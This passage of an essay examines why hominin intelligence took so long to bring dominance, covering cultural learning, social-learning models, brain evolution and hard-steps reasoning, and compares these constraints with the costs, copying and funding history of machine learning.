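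Henrich picked these expeditions because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often explorers fail. They show that intelligence is a poor substitute for inherited knowledge when time is short. Intelligence still matters, because a chimpanzee that grew up among the Cuna would not learn to build a canoe.

How people acquired such knowledge is less obvious, especially when the benefit is hard to notice. Bitter cassava, a root crop from South America, contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste and may make it edible, but the remaining cyanide still builds up in the body. A cook who goes by taste would stop too early. South Americans nevertheless developed a long procedure that makes the root safe.

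In Henrich's explanation, people can improve how they prepare the root without understanding cyanide. Families prepare it in slightly different ways, sometimes by mistake. A family that happens to process it more thoroughly has more and healthier children. People tend to copy those who are healthy and successful, so the neighbours copy many of that family's habits, including the recipe. Their children start from the better recipe and vary it again. Henrich thinks even practices with small benefits can spread this way, though they might take a thousand years.

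When cassava reached Africa, people ate it badly processed and developed goitre. This is good evidence that it is hard to work out how to process cassava safely, although it doesn't prove that South Americans found the procedure the way Henrich describes. Interviews with the Hadza about their bows, by Jacob Harris, Kim Hill and Boyd, also suggest that people can use a technology they only partly understand. The Hadza understood some of the mechanics but not how much the wood's compression matters, and they couldn't say what a different wood would do because they had never tried one.

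Knowledge of this kind takes years to learn. Henrich told Patel that male hunter-gatherers are at their physical peak in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40. At 18, the men don't yet bring in enough food to feed themselves.

### The start-up problem

Many animals learn from each other, but cumulative culture is rare outside humans, which is puzzling if it is so useful. Boyd and Richerson cite a review with 97 examples of socially learned differences in how animals feed, in species from baboons to lizards. But an animal could have learned almost all of these behaviors on its own. A young monkey that follows its mother finds the same food she does, and may learn to eat it without watching what she eats.

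Improvements to a skill don't build up when each individual learns it from scratch. Boyd and Richerson imagine early hominins who learn to strike useful flakes from stones because they spend time near others who do it. If one of them finds a better technique, it is lost when its inventor dies, because the others have each learned on their own. To keep the improvement, they must be able to acquire a new behaviour by watching it.

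Intelligence and group living aren't enough to produce the ability to learn by observation. Capuchin monkeys are very clever, use tools in the wild and live in groups, but laboratory experiments suggest that they don't learn this way. Boyd and Richerson warn, however, that researchers tend to accept that an animal is imitating only after ruling out every other explanation, and so may miss some cases.

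Boyd and Richerson argue that natural selection rarely favours the ability to learn from others, useful as it is, because the ability is hard to get started. It brings little benefit until others know a lot, which happens only once such learning is common.

In their simpler model, a skill adds *D* to an animal's fitness. An animal that works alone acquires the skill with probability *δ*. A social learner watches *n* members of the previous generation and copies the skill if any of them has it. Otherwise it works alone like the rest. In each generation there is a probability *γ* that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. The capacity for social learning costs *K*, for instance in brain tissue. If copying a skill takes as much effort as working it out alone, a rare social learner has the advantage only when:

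(1 − (1 − δ)^n) × (1 − γ) × D(1 − δ) > K

From left to right, the terms are the chance that at least one of the *n* animals has the skill, the chance that the skill still works, and the benefit of acquiring it for certain instead of with probability *δ*.

Once social learning is common, the skill spreads over the generations and there are more skilled animals to copy. When each learner watches one other animal, this divides the left side by γ + (1 − γ)δ, which is less than 1. The difference can be very large. Suppose the environment changes once in a hundred generations on average:

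| Chance of learning the skill alone | Social learning spreads from rarity if *K* is below | Social learning persists once common if *K* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% of *D* | 49% of *D* |
| 5% | 4.7% of *D* | 79% of *D* |
| 1% | 1.0% of *D* | 49% of *D* |

If one animal in twenty works out a skill alone, and the capacity for social learning lowers an animal's fitness by 10% of the skill's value, natural selection would preserve that capacity in a population that already had it. But selection could never establish it in a population without it, even though everyone would end up better off. Boyd and Richerson call this barrier an "adaptive valley".

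Animals in this model can learn the whole skill alone, so Boyd and Richerson built another in which behaviour improves by degrees. Each animal closes a small fraction *a* of the gap between its starting point and the best possible behaviour. If *a* is 5%, the first imitator can copy only animals that have closed 5% of the gap. If everyone imitates perfectly and the environment stays the same, each generation starts where the last one finished, and the population closes about 40% of the gap in ten generations and 92% in fifty. Imitation can spread when it is rare only if (1 − γ)*aH* exceeds the fitness lost by imitating, where *H* measures how far the population is from the best behaviour after the environment changes. The small *a* is the obstacle, because selection acts on what the first imitators gain, not on what their descendants might gain fifty generations later.

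### How hominins got past it

Boyd and Richerson suggest that the ability to learn by observation began as a side effect of theory of mind, the understanding that others have beliefs and goals of their own. An animal may need this understanding to imitate usefully. It could have evolved because it helped hominins predict what others in their group would do.

Henrich puts more weight on circumstances. He told Patel that several factors came together two or three million years ago in a primate that already had a large brain. Our ancestors had hands, so they could make and use tools that were worth copying. They may also have lived in large groups on the savanna for protection from its many predators. Henrich guesses that these groups had a few hundred members but says nobody is sure.

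Boyd and Richerson's formula shows why large groups would help. With the 5% skill from the table, a social learner that can watch twenty others instead of one has a 64% chance of finding a skilled model. The highest cost at which social learning can spread from rarity then rises from 4.7% of *D* to about 60%. This assumes the learner can tell which of the twenty is worth copying. A larger group doesn't help if nobody can discover the skill alone, because there is then nothing to copy.

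The other factor is a climate that changed at a moderate rate. Genes can adapt to an environment that changes very slowly, which leaves little need to learn, while very fast change makes the previous generation's knowledge out of date. Learning from others works best in between, and Henrich thinks more frequent climate change from about 2.5 million years ago put our ancestors in that range. The 1996 models assume that genetic adaptation can't keep up with the environment, so in them more frequent change only makes social learning less useful. Henrich's point depends on other models, in which genes, individual learning and cultural learning compete.

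A changing climate also affected every other species. *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* (1998) suggests that many animals became more sophisticated learners during this period, but only the human lineage got past the start-up problem. Baboons have hands and live on the savanna in large groups, but their brains are much smaller than an ape's. So Henrich's explanation requires all his factors together, and because only one lineage succeeded, it is hard to test whether the combination was what mattered.

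### Collective brains

Once cumulative culture starts, its growth depends on how many people can learn from one another. Henrich calls a population a collective brain, whose size and connections determine how much knowledge it can create and keep. More people make more discoveries and more useful mistakes, and a skill with many experts is less likely to die out. Shulman told Patel that he considers the great change in human evolution to be that our ancestors began to gain knowledge faster than they lost it. This led to larger populations, which could discover still more.

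Shulman cites the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of regions, in which technology seems to have advanced fastest in Eurasia, the largest connected landmass, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The order fits the theory, but the cases are few, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

Tasmania is the best-known example of a population losing skills. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its small population later gave up some of its fishing techniques. Henrich attributes such losses to isolation, arguing that people copy difficult skills imperfectly and that a small population has too few outstanding experts to make up for the errors. Critics, including the anthropologist Dwight Read, reply that a simpler set of tools may have been adequate for the island. The Tasmanians may also have stopped fishing because other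 food, such as seals, provided more for the same effort. One island isn't enough to determine whether they still needed the techniques they gave up, so the case is weak evidence without others like it.

Neanderthals are a more revealing case because they had large brains but lived in small groups. Their brains may have been larger than ours, and in primates a larger brain usually means more ability, so Henrich infers that the modern humans who replaced them may have been less able as individuals. Ancient DNA suggests that European Neanderthals lived in very small groups and that the incoming population was larger. If so, the collective brain could have decided the outcome. This is a problem for the view that neurons alone gave humans their advantage, unless Neanderthals somehow had fewer neurons in a larger brain.

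It is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's view, since a skull doesn't show how the brain inside it was organised. Henrich notes that geneticists haven't found any obviously big changes in the DNA of the expanding population, but small changes can matter. The population may have started small, with between 1,000 and 10,000 people about 70,000 years ago by Patel's estimate. Henrich says nobody knows what gave these people their advantage. Some researchers suggest bows and arrows, while he suspects a package of tools and social practices that kept groups in contact.

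The later expansion of the Inuit shows what such a package might look like. They spread from northern Alaska to Greenland with bows, dog sleds, whaling boats and customs that kept distant communities connected. They displaced the Dorset, an earlier Arctic people who had no bows. But Henrich thinks the Dorset probably once had better technology. As they spread out, their languages diverged, they lost touch with one another and their skills began to disappear. He expects that human history contained many such expansions followed by collapses, and "not one giant long march to victory". On this view, a people can lose an advantage based on shared knowledge without becoming less intelligent.

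Human brains may have shrunk while societies became more capable. Henrich says brains have been shrinking for 10,000 years, and suggests that specialisation allowed each person to know less. Patel objected that DNA from ancient Europeans shows signs of selection for intelligence over the same period. Henrich replied that the genetic score in question predicts education, and that there were no schools 8,000 years ago. Neither argument settles whether individuals became less able, but societies clearly didn't need larger brains to become more powerful.

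### What each explanation implies for machines

If the number of neurons was decisive, the machine equivalent is scale. Developers could expect larger models with more training to keep gaining abilities, even if they had no special insight into how intelligence works. Shulman finds this part of the human story the most relevant to AI.

If better organisation of the brain was decisive, better algorithms matter more, and computing power is a poor guide to when machines will overtake people. Yudkowsky argues that there is no fixed hardware threshold, because each improvement in the algorithms changes how much a given computer can do. A large advance might then need no new chips. But more hardware can also make a better algorithm more valuable, so he doesn't treat the two as independent.

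If culture was decisive, an isolated machine might be in a similar position to Strain's party in Darien. It would need access to existing knowledge and ways to add to it. Machines don't face the original start-up problem, because they can begin with what humans have written down. They could also share what they learn far more easily than humans can. Patel suggested to Henrich that AIs could copy everything they know, communicate without words and increase their population almost without limit. Henrich agreed that AI has great potential to expand the collective brain. But he pointed out that many human innovations came from chance meetings and copying errors, and he worried that a very uniform system would have too little of either.

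It is also unclear how much remains to be gained from sharing knowledge better. If humans got most of the benefit when they first became able to accumulate knowledge, even perfect sharing between machines would add much less. Yudkowsky doubts that they did, because the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing. He also does not think communication could have been enough without individual intelligence. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between brains, he expects that they would never understand linear algebra.

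The cultural explanation also changes what a machine would have to surpass. Gorillas are at the mercy of a very large number of people with knowledge built up over thousands of years, rather than any one clever human. A machine could be more intelligent than any individual person and still be less capable than all of those people together.

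## Whether the long delay was a series of failures

Humans needed inherited knowledge and large, connected populations before their intelligence gave them much power over other species. What earlier hominins gained from their large brains is less clear. Perhaps large brains were mostly a disadvantage to them, and intelligence became decisive only after a long series of failures. Anyone who believes this could expect machine intelligence to disappoint for a long time too, and then suddenly succeed.

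"Failure" could mean three things here. Lineages may have grown large brains and died out. Large-brained species may have survived without gaining power over others. Or large brains may have harmed the animals that had them but benefited descendants thousands of generations later. Natural selection can produce the first two outcomes but not the third, because it can't favor a trait that is harmful now for the sake of a later benefit.

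### Why losses could not buy a later gain

A company can lose money for a decade if its investors expect profits afterwards. Evolution has no foresight, so natural selection has nothing like that expectation.

Suppose a gene enlarges the brain, lowers its carriers' fitness by 1%, and would bring a huge benefit after 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years. While the gene is rare, its share of the population falls by about 1% per generation. After 100 generations it has 37% of its original share, and after 1,000 it has 0.004%. A new mutation starts with a single carrier, so in practice no carriers would be left to benefit.

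Even helpful mutations usually disappear. Yudkowsky gives the standard results that a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do it. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 220,000 years. Each step towards a larger brain therefore had to raise fitness almost at once, and by enough to overcome a high risk of being lost by chance.

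The same arithmetic explains how evolution can be slow without anyone failing. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, selection can't favour B until A is common. Three such steps in a row, each with a 3% advantage, would take more than 60,000 years even if the right mutations turned up immediately. Throughout, animals with the new genes would do slightly better than their neighbours. But where the intermediate stages don't help, evolution usually gets stuck. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times because useful intermediate forms are so rare.

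There are two partial exceptions. A slightly harmful gene can spread by luck, but only if its effect on fitness is smaller than roughly 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the population size. For a population of 10,000, that is 0.005%. The brain uses a fifth of the body's resting energy, so its growth could hardly have escaped selection this way. A trait can also gain a new use, as theory of mind may have done when it made imitation possible, but it must still have been worth having in its earlier role.

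### Large-brained lineages that died out

Only one hominin species is alive today, so extinction was common. The figures below are approximate, and the dates depend on which fossils have survived.

| Hominin | Typical brain volume | Span in the fossil record |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 450 cm³ | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago |
| *Paranthropus boisei* | 500 cm³ | 2.3 to 1.2 million years ago |
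| *Homo erectus* | 600 to 1,200 cm³ | 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago |
| Neanderthals | 1,450 cm³ | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 400 cm³ | 100,000 to 50,000 years ago |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1,350 cm³ | 300,000 years ago to the present |

Hominins with small brains died out too, and *Homo erectus* lasted longer than any other species in the table. Six species are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in the table suggests that large brains caused lineages to die out. A species can also disappear from the fossil record because it evolved into another. Some populations of *Homo erectus*, or of a very similar species, were probably our ancestors, so it would be strange to count them as failures.

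Neanderthals are the best case of a large-brained people who did die out, although most people alive today carry a little of their DNA. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* describes an earlier contraction, after which a single maternal lineage expanded rapidly and largely replaced the lineages from before 65,000 years ago. Their numbers fell again after about 45,000 years ago and reached a minimum around 42,000 years ago, shortly before they disappeared. So Neanderthals had already recovered once with much the same brains. By the second decline, modern humans were spreading through Europe, and the area that suited Neanderthals was also close to its smallest. Either change could explain why they didn't recover again, without their large brains being the cause.

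Our ancestors may have come close to dying out. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) estimated that the population had about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The estimate came from applying a new method, FitCoal, to the genomes of 3,154 living people. FitCoal uses the number of people who carry each genetic variant, because a population that was once tiny leaves a different mix of rare and common variants from one that was always large. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* reports that scientists have blamed a colder, drier climate in Africa for the decline.

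Other geneticists doubt that the crash happened. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the crash fits the data worse than one without it. Deng, Nielsen and Song, in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, call the result a likely statistical artefact. They note that the signal appears in African populations but not in others, which is suspicious because a crash so long ago should have affected the ancestors of both. However, the later bottleneck among people who left Africa could hide an older one.

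The dispute continues. The original team has defended FitCoal's speed and accuracy in a new paper, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues' *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (2026), according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). But a method can calculate accurately and still assume the wrong kind of population history. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* argues that modern humans descend from two populations that separated and later mixed. It also infers a sharp bottleneck, but only in one of the two, after they separated.

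Fossils are unlikely to settle the matter soon. In their commentary *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer note that remains from the period are sparse and too old to yield DNA. They also argue that humans probably lived across much of Africa and beyond at the time, so whatever caused the crash had limited or short-lived effects on the other populations (quoted in Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*). If populations of similar intelligence fared so differently, a crash in one would be evidence of bad luck or a bad location, rather than of intelligence failing.

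### Survival without dominance

There is much better evidence that hominins survived for long periods without becoming dominant. They were making teardrop-shaped stone handaxes by about 1.7 million years ago, and their descendants were still making recognisably similar ones more than a million years later. Improvements may have been lost when their inventors died, because the start-up problem was unsolved or only partly solved.

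Hominin brains grew a good deal while the handaxe barely changed. Natural selection would not have kept enlarging an organ that uses so much energy without some benefit, so the larger brains must have been useful in ways that leave no trace in stone. Shulman mentioned some social uses to Patel, such as remembering which members of the group have helped you and which are dangerous. Hominins could also have become better at finding plants, working wood or following animals. A stable stone toolkit is therefore poor evidence that they had no use for their intelligence.

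*Homo sapiens* then lived for about 290,000 years without farming. There were perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago, roughly the number of gorillas alive now. An observer counting animals would have had little reason to pick out humans. But humans were surviving, and before they began farming they had settled in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic.

Humans also had some dominance over other species during those years. The Neanderthals disappeared soon after modern humans reached Europe. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, although researchers disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed. Human power over other species seems to have grown in stages, and farming was one of the later ones.

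### Whether intelligence has succeeded at all

David Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that it is too early to call even the eventual outcome a success. He points out that judging species by their technology or control of the environment favours intelligence, and he prefers to judge a lineage by how long it lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. He thinks even another 100 million years of human survival would only begin to count as meaningful evidence for intelligence.

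Klotz compares whole groups with a single species. There have been many species of horseshoe crab and shark, and most are extinct. Mammals would be a fairer match for sharks, and they have lasted more than 200 million years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted nearly twice as long with a brain larger than any living ape's. Klotz concedes that looking at survivors leaves out the simple lineages that died out. His narrower claim, that no generally intelligent lineage has yet lasted as long as the horseshoe crabs, is true but unsurprising, since none arose early enough.

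Klotz also cites two studies of living animals. Daniel Sol and colleagues (2007) found lower death rates among birds with relatively large brains. Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016) found that larger-brained mammals are more likely to go extinct, because large brains bring longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Klotz concludes that a large brain can help the individual while endangering the species. This is possible in principle, because selection favours individuals that leave more descendants, even if the species becomes more likely to die out.

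The two studies don't establish it, however, because one is about birds and the other about mammals. Today's endangered species are also an imperfect guide to the distant past, because humans are now the main threat to most of them. We hunt them and clear their habitat, and slow-breeding animals can't replace their losses quickly enough. Gorillas, which have large brains, are endangered for this reason. Their position is evidence of what happens to a fairly intelligent species that lives alongside a dominant one, not of how long gorillas would have lasted without us.

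Klotz uses mass extinctions as another test. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. Small animals survived more often, as did those that ate many kinds of food or could shelter in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. Across mass extinctions, the best predictor of a group's survival is how widely it ranges. Intelligence is not among the predictors in the studies he cites.

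But no species alive then had anything like human intelligence, so these events couldn't test whether it helps a species survive. Klotz acknowledges this but replies that there is still no positive evidence that it does. Yet he also says that intelligence enabled humans to live in almost every habitat, and people eat an unusually wide variety of foods. A wide geographic range and a varied diet are two of the traits he credits with helping animals survive. Intelligence may therefore protect a species indirectly, by giving it these traits.

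Klotz's most original argument is that intelligence creates its own dangers. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks no other way of surviving endangers the species that relies on it as much. Cyanobacteria come closer than he allows, since they added oxygen to the atmosphere, and it was poisonous to much of the life of the time. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are still a fair reason to doubt that humans will last. He adds that other civilisations' apparent absence from the universe could be explained if they tended to destroy themselves, but it could be explained equally well if they hardly ever arose.

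Klotz distinguishes survival from usefulness and from moral worth, but he also says that the case for building AI to solve human problems depends on "survival-relevant value", so that doubts about survival undermine it. This doesn't follow, because a technology can improve billions of lives without changing how long humanity lasts. Eradicating smallpox was enormously useful, although the disease had never threatened to end the human species. Understanding or beauty may also be worth having even if they don't last long.

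Persistence is also different from dominance, and the gorilla argument is about dominance. Horseshoe crabs have outlasted the dinosaurs, yet people catch them and use their blood to test medicines. If humans died out next century, the fate of gorillas would still have depended on humans for many generations. Klotz gives good reasons not to call intelligence a proven survival strategy, but those reasons don't weaken the link between intelligence and power.

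### What one success can show

Everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve belongs to a species that has it, which creates a selection effect. Even if intelligence appeared on only one planet in a trillion, the people there would look back on an unbroken line of ancestors who survived and had children. We therefore can't tell directly from human history whether our lineage was likely to succeed or very lucky.

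Shulman and Bostrom examined the problem in a 2012 paper that Yudkowsky summarises. How far to correct for the selection effect depends on unresolved questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Under some answers to those questions, no correction is necessary, and under the others, the timing of evolutionary events provides a clue.

In the hard-steps model, a hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than the time a planet stays habitable. Yudkowsky compares passing several such steps to picking five locks in five hours, when the easiest takes ten hours on average and others take a hundred. Very few people will succeed. But a lock that takes a hundred hours on average is about as likely to open in the first hour as in the fifth, so a lock's difficulty mostly affects how many people succeed and has little effect on when they open it. Those who open all five will tend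 to open them at fairly even intervals over the five hours, whichever locks were hardest.

If there were *n* hard steps in a habitable period of length *T*, the chance that a given gap between them lasted no longer than *t* is:

1 − (1 − t/T)^n

If Earth is habitable for five billion years in all and intelligence required five hard steps, the average gap would be about 830 million years. The chance that a particular gap lasted six million years or less, roughly the time since our split from chimpanzees, would be 0.6%. The chance that it lasted 50 million years or less, Yudkowsky's figure for the time since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice, would be 5%. He concludes that any hard steps probably came earlier, perhaps with the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, and that the path from chimpanzee-like intelligence to ours was about as easy as it looks.

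This reasoning is limited because the model assumes that each step has a small chance of happening in every period. A single piece of luck, such as surviving one terrible drought, would not show in the timing. The model also would not count a step as hard if it took 50 million years on average, though most ape lineages might never complete it.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They argue that an innovation can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have made it and died out without leaving a trace, or the first to succeed may have prevented others from following. Major steps may also have had to wait for environmental changes, such as a rise in oxygen, and then happened fairly soon afterwards. Hominins are a plausible small-scale example of how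 an innovation can come to look unique. Several large-brained kinds were alive 100,000 years ago, and if modern humans helped to eliminate the others, we are partly responsible for being the only one left.

The selection effect doesn't distort the evidence from crows and octopuses, because humans could exist even if those animals had never become clever. The lineages of birds and mammals split from each other more than 300 million years ago, and both split from that of octopuses over half a billion years ago. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to extract insects, and octopuses solve puzzles to reach food. Flexible problem-solving has thus evolved more than once from ancestors with much simpler brains.

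Neither octopuses nor crows have accumulated technology. An octopus usually lives only a year or two, and the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young have no parent to learn from. A crow lives longer and has a family, but it has only a beak to work with, and its brain must be light enough to carry in flight. These animals suggest that fairly high intelligence is not a fluke, but that it isn't enough for dominance. They also did well enough without dominance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence short of the human level is a failure.

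### Brain growth and rising returns

Yudkowsky thinks hominin evolution shows success, not failure. If more thinking had been of little use, a more efficient brain should have shrunk and freed resources for the rest of the body. Instead, hominin brains grew. He infers that the marginal return on brain tissue (the benefit of adding a little more) rose as brains became better organised.

"Rising" is easy to misunderstand here. Let the benefit of a brain of size *S* be *b* ln(*S*), so that each additional gram is worth less than the one before, and let its cost be *cS*. The marginal return is *b*/*S*, and the best size is where this equals the cost per gram:

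S = b / c

The brain may have grown four times as large because *b* quadrupled, as Yudkowsky supposes. In that case, a gram of brain tissue became more valuable at any given brain size, although returns still diminished as the brain grew. But the brain would have grown just as much if *b* had stayed the same and *c* had fallen to a quarter of its value. Cooking, better food or a larger energy budget could have made brain tissue easier to feed. We can't tell from the brain's growth which explanation is right, and probably both contributed. Yudkowsky himself says that we can learn very little from the growth about the size of the returns.

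Yudkowsky also argues from the pace of evolution. By his dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to evolve into *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later stage should have taken far longer, but brain size seems to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate. One objection is that selection may have become stronger as hominins competed more on cleverness and less on strength, which would make progress look easier than it was. He replies that this can't hide a collapse in returns, because mutations with tiny advantages rarely spread. He allows an exception for sexual selection, in which being slightly cleverer than a rival could bring the large reward of a mate.

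He also argues that if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with us, just as many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. This argument is weaker, because we did have near-equals, such as the Neanderthals, who made complex tools until about 40,000 years ago. The gap opened because our closest rivals disappeared, so it is not good evidence about how hard it was to become more intelligent.

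The pace of brain growth is still hard to reconcile with a long series of failures, which should have produced repeated growth and collapse. The brain of *Homo floresiensis* may have shrunk, but the main trend was upwards for about two million years. The growth eventually stopped, and Yudkowsky doubts that the birth canal was the only limit, because some people have large heads and their mothers survived the birth.

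In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation. The argument is that intelligence rose gradually and civilisation began as soon as there was enough of it. If a less intelligent ancestor could have started one, it would have done so first. Humans should therefore be close to the minimum, and much greater intelligence should be possible.

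The phrase "as soon as" is doubtful because farming began so long after brains had reached their modern size. It arose independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within a few thousand years, among peoples whose ancestors had separated tens of thousands of years earlier. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had the ability and that something else was missing. Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger have argued that ice-age climates were too dry and changeable for farming, and that the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. People may also have lacked the accumulated knowledge. Humans could then have been well above the minimum intelligence needed for a long time. There may still be plenty of room above human intelligence, but we can't infer how much from the date of the first civilisations.

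## How machine learning changes the costs and the starting point

Large brains gave hominins little power for a long time. The likely reasons include scarce food, early death and the difficulty of starting cumulative culture. AI developers work under different conditions. If machines face no similar obstacles, the time hominins took to gain power is a poor guide to how long machines will take.

Machine learning has no obvious counterpart to evolution. Training resembles an animal's lifetime of learning, because it changes one system step by step in response to data. The closest counterpart to natural selection is the process in which developers try many kinds of model and training method and keep what works. But training also produces some of what evolution provides to animals, since a new model usually starts from random numbers, while a newborn animal already has a brain that its genes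 have shaped.

| | Animals | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the process favours | Traits that leave more surviving descendants | Low error in training, then usefulness to developers and customers |
| Who pays for failure | The animal and its offspring | Developers and investors |
| What limits learning | Death, hunger and delayed breeding | Money, data and chips |
| What a newcomer starts with | Genes and parental care, plus culture in humans | Published methods and human writing |
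| How copies arise | Birth, after which each animal learns afresh | Exact copying of the trained model |

Once a developer has paid to train a model, it can run as many copies as it has computers for, whereas a skilled hunter can't transfer thirty years of practice to a child. Shulman told Patel that the copies could also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person does.

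Exact copying also keeps knowledge from decaying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 people at 90% accuracy and 20 at 95%. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, takes this doubling as a sign that culture may have become much more useful once hominins copied each other a little better. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so a model's skills needn't degrade when the model is copied.

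### What another unit of learning costs

In the mortality model, an animal's best stopping point was where *B′(T)/B(T)* = *m*, which can also be written:

B′(T) = m × B(T)

The right side is the expected loss from learning for another month. It is the death rate multiplied by the value of everything the animal has learned so far, so an animal that knows more has more to lose by waiting.

A developer buys compute instead. If *C* is the amount of compute, *k* its price per unit and *B(C)* the benefit of the finished model, the developer's profit is *B(C)* − *kC*. This is largest where:

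B′(C) = k

Each additional unit of compute costs *k* no matter how much the model has already learned, so the total cost rises linearly with the amount of learning, while an animal's chance of surviving long enough to finish learning falls exponentially. The table uses Shulman's example of an animal with a 50% chance of dying every three months and counts three months of learning as one unit.

| Units of learning | Animals that survive to finish | Developer's bill |
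|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 2 |
| 5 | 3% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10 |

The two formulas also give different results when intelligence becomes more valuable. If the benefit grows with the square root of compute, so that *B* = *b*√*C*, the best amount of compute is (*b*/2*k*)². When everything the model does becomes ten times as valuable, the developer should buy a hundred times as much compute. The same change would not affect an animal's best learning time. A richer market for intelligence can therefore lead directly to more training, even though a richer environment need not lead to longer childhoods.

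Time also matters less to a developer. A developer can give a model more training in the same time by running more chips at once, whereas an animal can get more experience only by living longer. When hardware fails during training, engineers restart from the last saved copy of the model. Competition is the nearest equivalent to external mortality, since a model that takes too long to train may be out of date when it is ready.

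Shulman thinks early death has left animals with far too little training for the size of their brains. He bases this on Chinchilla scaling, a rule from DeepMind for how much data a model of a given size should learn from. He says the rule would recommend many millions of years of education for a brain of human size. Nobody knows whether brains follow the same rule as artificial networks, so the number is only suggestive. Brains also learn much more from each experience. By common estimates, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words.

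Machine learning removes the risk of dying young, but it can still run into diminishing returns. Progress may not be linear even when costs are. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, and so about a hundred times the compute. Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic case in which ability grows only with the logarithm of computing power. Each equal step in ability might then take ten times as much compute as the one before, and developers would eventually stop paying for it.

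### AI's own costly failures

AI has had expensive disappointments too. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network (a system of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells). The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections can't perform some very simple tasks, such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but there was no widely known way to train them, and most of the field lost interest.

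Money for AI as a whole became scarce in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government, which then cut support for AI at most universities. American defence funding also became harder to get.

In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. One of them, XCON, configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation and, by the company's own estimate, saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. But rules for one job were little help with another, and keeping thousands of them up to date was expensive. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars without reaching its main goals. Researchers call periods of scarce funding, like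 the one that followed these failures, "AI winters".

Neural networks regained popularity partly through ideas developed while they were out of favour. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group was using it to read handwritten postcodes. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their network relied heavily on these 1980s methods, but it learned from over a million images and ran on two graphics chips made for video games.

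For about 25 years, AI researchers had most of the method but too little data and compute to show what it could do. This is the closest parallel in AI to the long gap between modern brains and farming. The causes were different, but in both cases an ability seems to have existed long before the outside conditions it needed.

Investors can accept a loss for the sake of a later gain if the possible gain is large enough. Evolution has no equivalent, because natural selection can't favor a trait that is harmful now for a benefit that comes later. A project that costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of earning $3 billion has an expected return of $150 million, so it can be a good investment even though it will probably fail. Investors do lose patience, though, and funding then falls, as it did in the AI winters.

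Failed projects also leave knowledge behind. Rosenblatt died in 1971, when few people were interested in neural networks, but his papers stayed in libraries and the next generation could build on them. Unlike a harmful gene, an approach can therefore keep getting closer to success through several commercial failures.

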